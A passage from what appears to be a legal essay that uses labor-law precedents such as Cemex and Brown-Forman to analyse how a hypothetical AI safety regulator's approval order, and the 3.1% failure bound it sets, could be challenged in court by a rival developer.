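Without such a command, a developer denied approval would probably quote *Brown-Forman*. That decision's objection to remedies meant only to deter others is specific to labor law. McKeague took it from *Republic Steel* (1940), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that if deterrence alone could justify a remedy, the Board could invent any penalty it liked.

An AI regulator would have no violation to remedy when A applied, so a judge would have little reason to criticise it for considering future effects. The objection to deterrence would apply only if the regulator punished one developer mainly to deter the others.

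The rest of the decision could apply more widely. McKeague also relied on the APA's separate definitions of rules and orders, which apply to nearly every federal agency, and he called the limit he drew from them "a familiar and unremarkable administrative law concept". The Fifth Circuit has already applied both of his tests to a licensing scheme in *NicQuid*.

However, neither test suits a first approval very well. Judges who ask whether the agency derived its standard from the facts of the case could end up rewarding the less sensible method. A regulator that simply adopted A's score as the limit would pass. A more careful regulator that based the limit on a study of how persistent attackers are and how much harm a single success could do might fail, as the Labor Board did when it cited decades of experience with other employers.

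A's case should easily meet McKeague's other test, whether the agency created the standard to resolve the dispute in front of it. Unlike the Board, the regulator has no older standard to apply, so it has to give "reasonable assurance" some meaning before it can decide. The test is harder to meet in later cases. Suppose a third developer, C, shows a bound of 0.8% and the regulator uses the order approving C to tighten the limit from 3.1% to 1%. C would have passed under either limit, so the regulator didn't need the tighter one to decide C's application.

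Licensing has its own weakness, since an application may have no opponent. In defending *Cemex*, Mathis relied partly on an earlier Sixth Circuit decision about the FAA that identified several signs of a real adjudication. A complaint started the process, the agency ruled against the losing party in writing, the decision applied to the parties named in the complaint, and the loser could appeal. A's approval would have a written decision and a named party, but it would not begin with a complaint or rule against anyone.

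Shahriari-Parsa values argument between opponents partly because it helps protect agencies from capture by interest groups. That safeguard would be largely missing here. A would object to a bound it could not meet, but it would have no reason to argue that 3.1% was too lenient. It might even welcome a limit that its rivals would struggle to meet.

The lack of an opponent does not turn the approval into a rule, since the APA's definition of adjudication does not require one. But it is a good reason for judges to give the precedent less weight when the regulator uses it against B. They should expect the regulator to consider objections that nobody had an interest in raising the first time. McKeague's complaint that the Board cited its precedent without defending it therefore applies to licensing better than either of his two tests.

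The regulator could also supply some opposition itself by assigning officials to argue against approval, or by inviting rival developers and independent researchers to file briefs. Mathis noted that the Labor Board had asked the public for briefs before it adopted the policy that the Sixth Circuit upheld in *Kindred Nursing*. Briefs would not satisfy a statute that required a regulation, but they would make it harder for B to claim that the regulator had heard only from A.

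### Who would bring the case

A has no reason to challenge its own approval, and probably no right to. Courts hear challenges from people harmed by an order, and they generally will not correct an agency's reasoning for a party that got what it asked for.

B might object as soon as it read A's order, but a judge would probably tell it to wait until the regulator had refused its application. Members of the public would have trouble showing that the approval harmed them in particular, unless Congress gave them a right to sue. Outsiders have some hope, since Ethyl succeeded in challenging the testing programme even though it was not a carmaker. An AI equivalent might be a company that sells safety filters to several developers. But Ethyl challenged a programme that the EPA had adopted by rule, and a court might be less willing to let an outsider challenge the approval of one model.

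Even a party that loses before an agency may not get a court to examine the new standard. Cemex asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the Board's bargaining order, but the court upheld it under the old *Gissel* standard and did not rule on the new one, as Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board's Cemex Doctrine Ignored in Ninth Circuit Review* (2026) reported. The decision was unpublished, according to Proskauer's *Cemex Status Quo* (2026), so it offers other employers little guidance. The first appeals court ruling on the new standard came in the distillery's case, just over two and a half years after the Board announced the standard, which is long enough for a frontier developer to replace its model several times.

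B's position would be much like the distillery's. It should raise its objection with the regulator before going to court, because judges often refuse to consider an argument that the agency had no chance to answer. It should also make the argument properly, which the e-cigarette companies failed to do before the Supreme Court.

The choice of court could matter as much as the quality of the argument. Several leading developers are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. If the statute allowed suits in a developer's home circuit, those companies would start in a court that recently ruled for the agency on a similar question. If the statute sent every case to the D.C. Circuit, B would have to overcome decisions such as *ITServe*, and *Brown-Forman*, as a ruling from another circuit, would not bind the court.

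### What B would win

A procedural victory can have a modest effect. In *MST Express v. Department of Transportation* (1997), a trucking company and a truckers' group challenged the company's "conditional" safety rating, arguing that the agency had based it on an unpublished regulation. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the rating that March and returned the matter to the agency, as the FHWA later recorded, "for such further action as it may wish to take".

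By late May the agency had published its rating method as an interim rule and proposed a permanent one. In *Safety Fitness Procedures; Safety Ratings* (1997), the FHWA invited comments but planned to use the method in the meantime. The truckers' group later asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel every existing safety rating. The court held that the group lacked standing to make that request and rejected its other challenges. The company's victory had removed only its own rating.

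The truckers got a comment period because Congress had required a regulation, but B might not get even that. If the regulator's mistake was citing an unpublished order or failing to answer B's arguments, the court would normally set aside the refusal and tell the regulator to decide again. The regulator could then defend the 3.1% bound properly, or drop it and refuse B because five failures in 200 tests, even with B's monitoring, did not give reasonable assurance. It could do either without consulting the public.

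A public comment period would become likely only if the court held that imposing the bound required a rule and the regulator still wanted a general bound. Even then, the regulator could postpone the rule and judge each application on its own facts.

A ruling for B in one circuit might not stop the regulator from applying the bound to developers in other circuits. After the Sixth Circuit rejected *Cemex* in *Brown-Forman*, Proskauer's *On the Rocks* (2026) told employers that the Labor Board would keep applying *Cemex* until the Board or the Supreme Court reversed it. The Board called the Sixth Circuit's analysis "flawed" in a brief to the Ninth Circuit, according to Dinsmore's *NLRB Asks Sixth Circuit to Revisit its Rejection of Cemex* (2026).

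B would also gain less from a remand than Brown-Forman did. The Sixth Circuit refused to enforce the bargaining order, so Brown-Forman did not have to bargain under it while the Board reconsidered. After a remand, B would still have no approval, so the statute would still forbid it to release its model. A could keep selling its own model because nobody had challenged A's approval.

A better explanation from the regulator is the most useful thing B could win. If a court remanded the order, the regulator would have to explain why B's monitoring did not offset its higher failure rate, and B could use that explanation to prepare its next safety case. But if the model will be out of date before the regulator responds, B may prefer to run 2,000 more tests, even with a strong legal argument that the regulator should never have required them.
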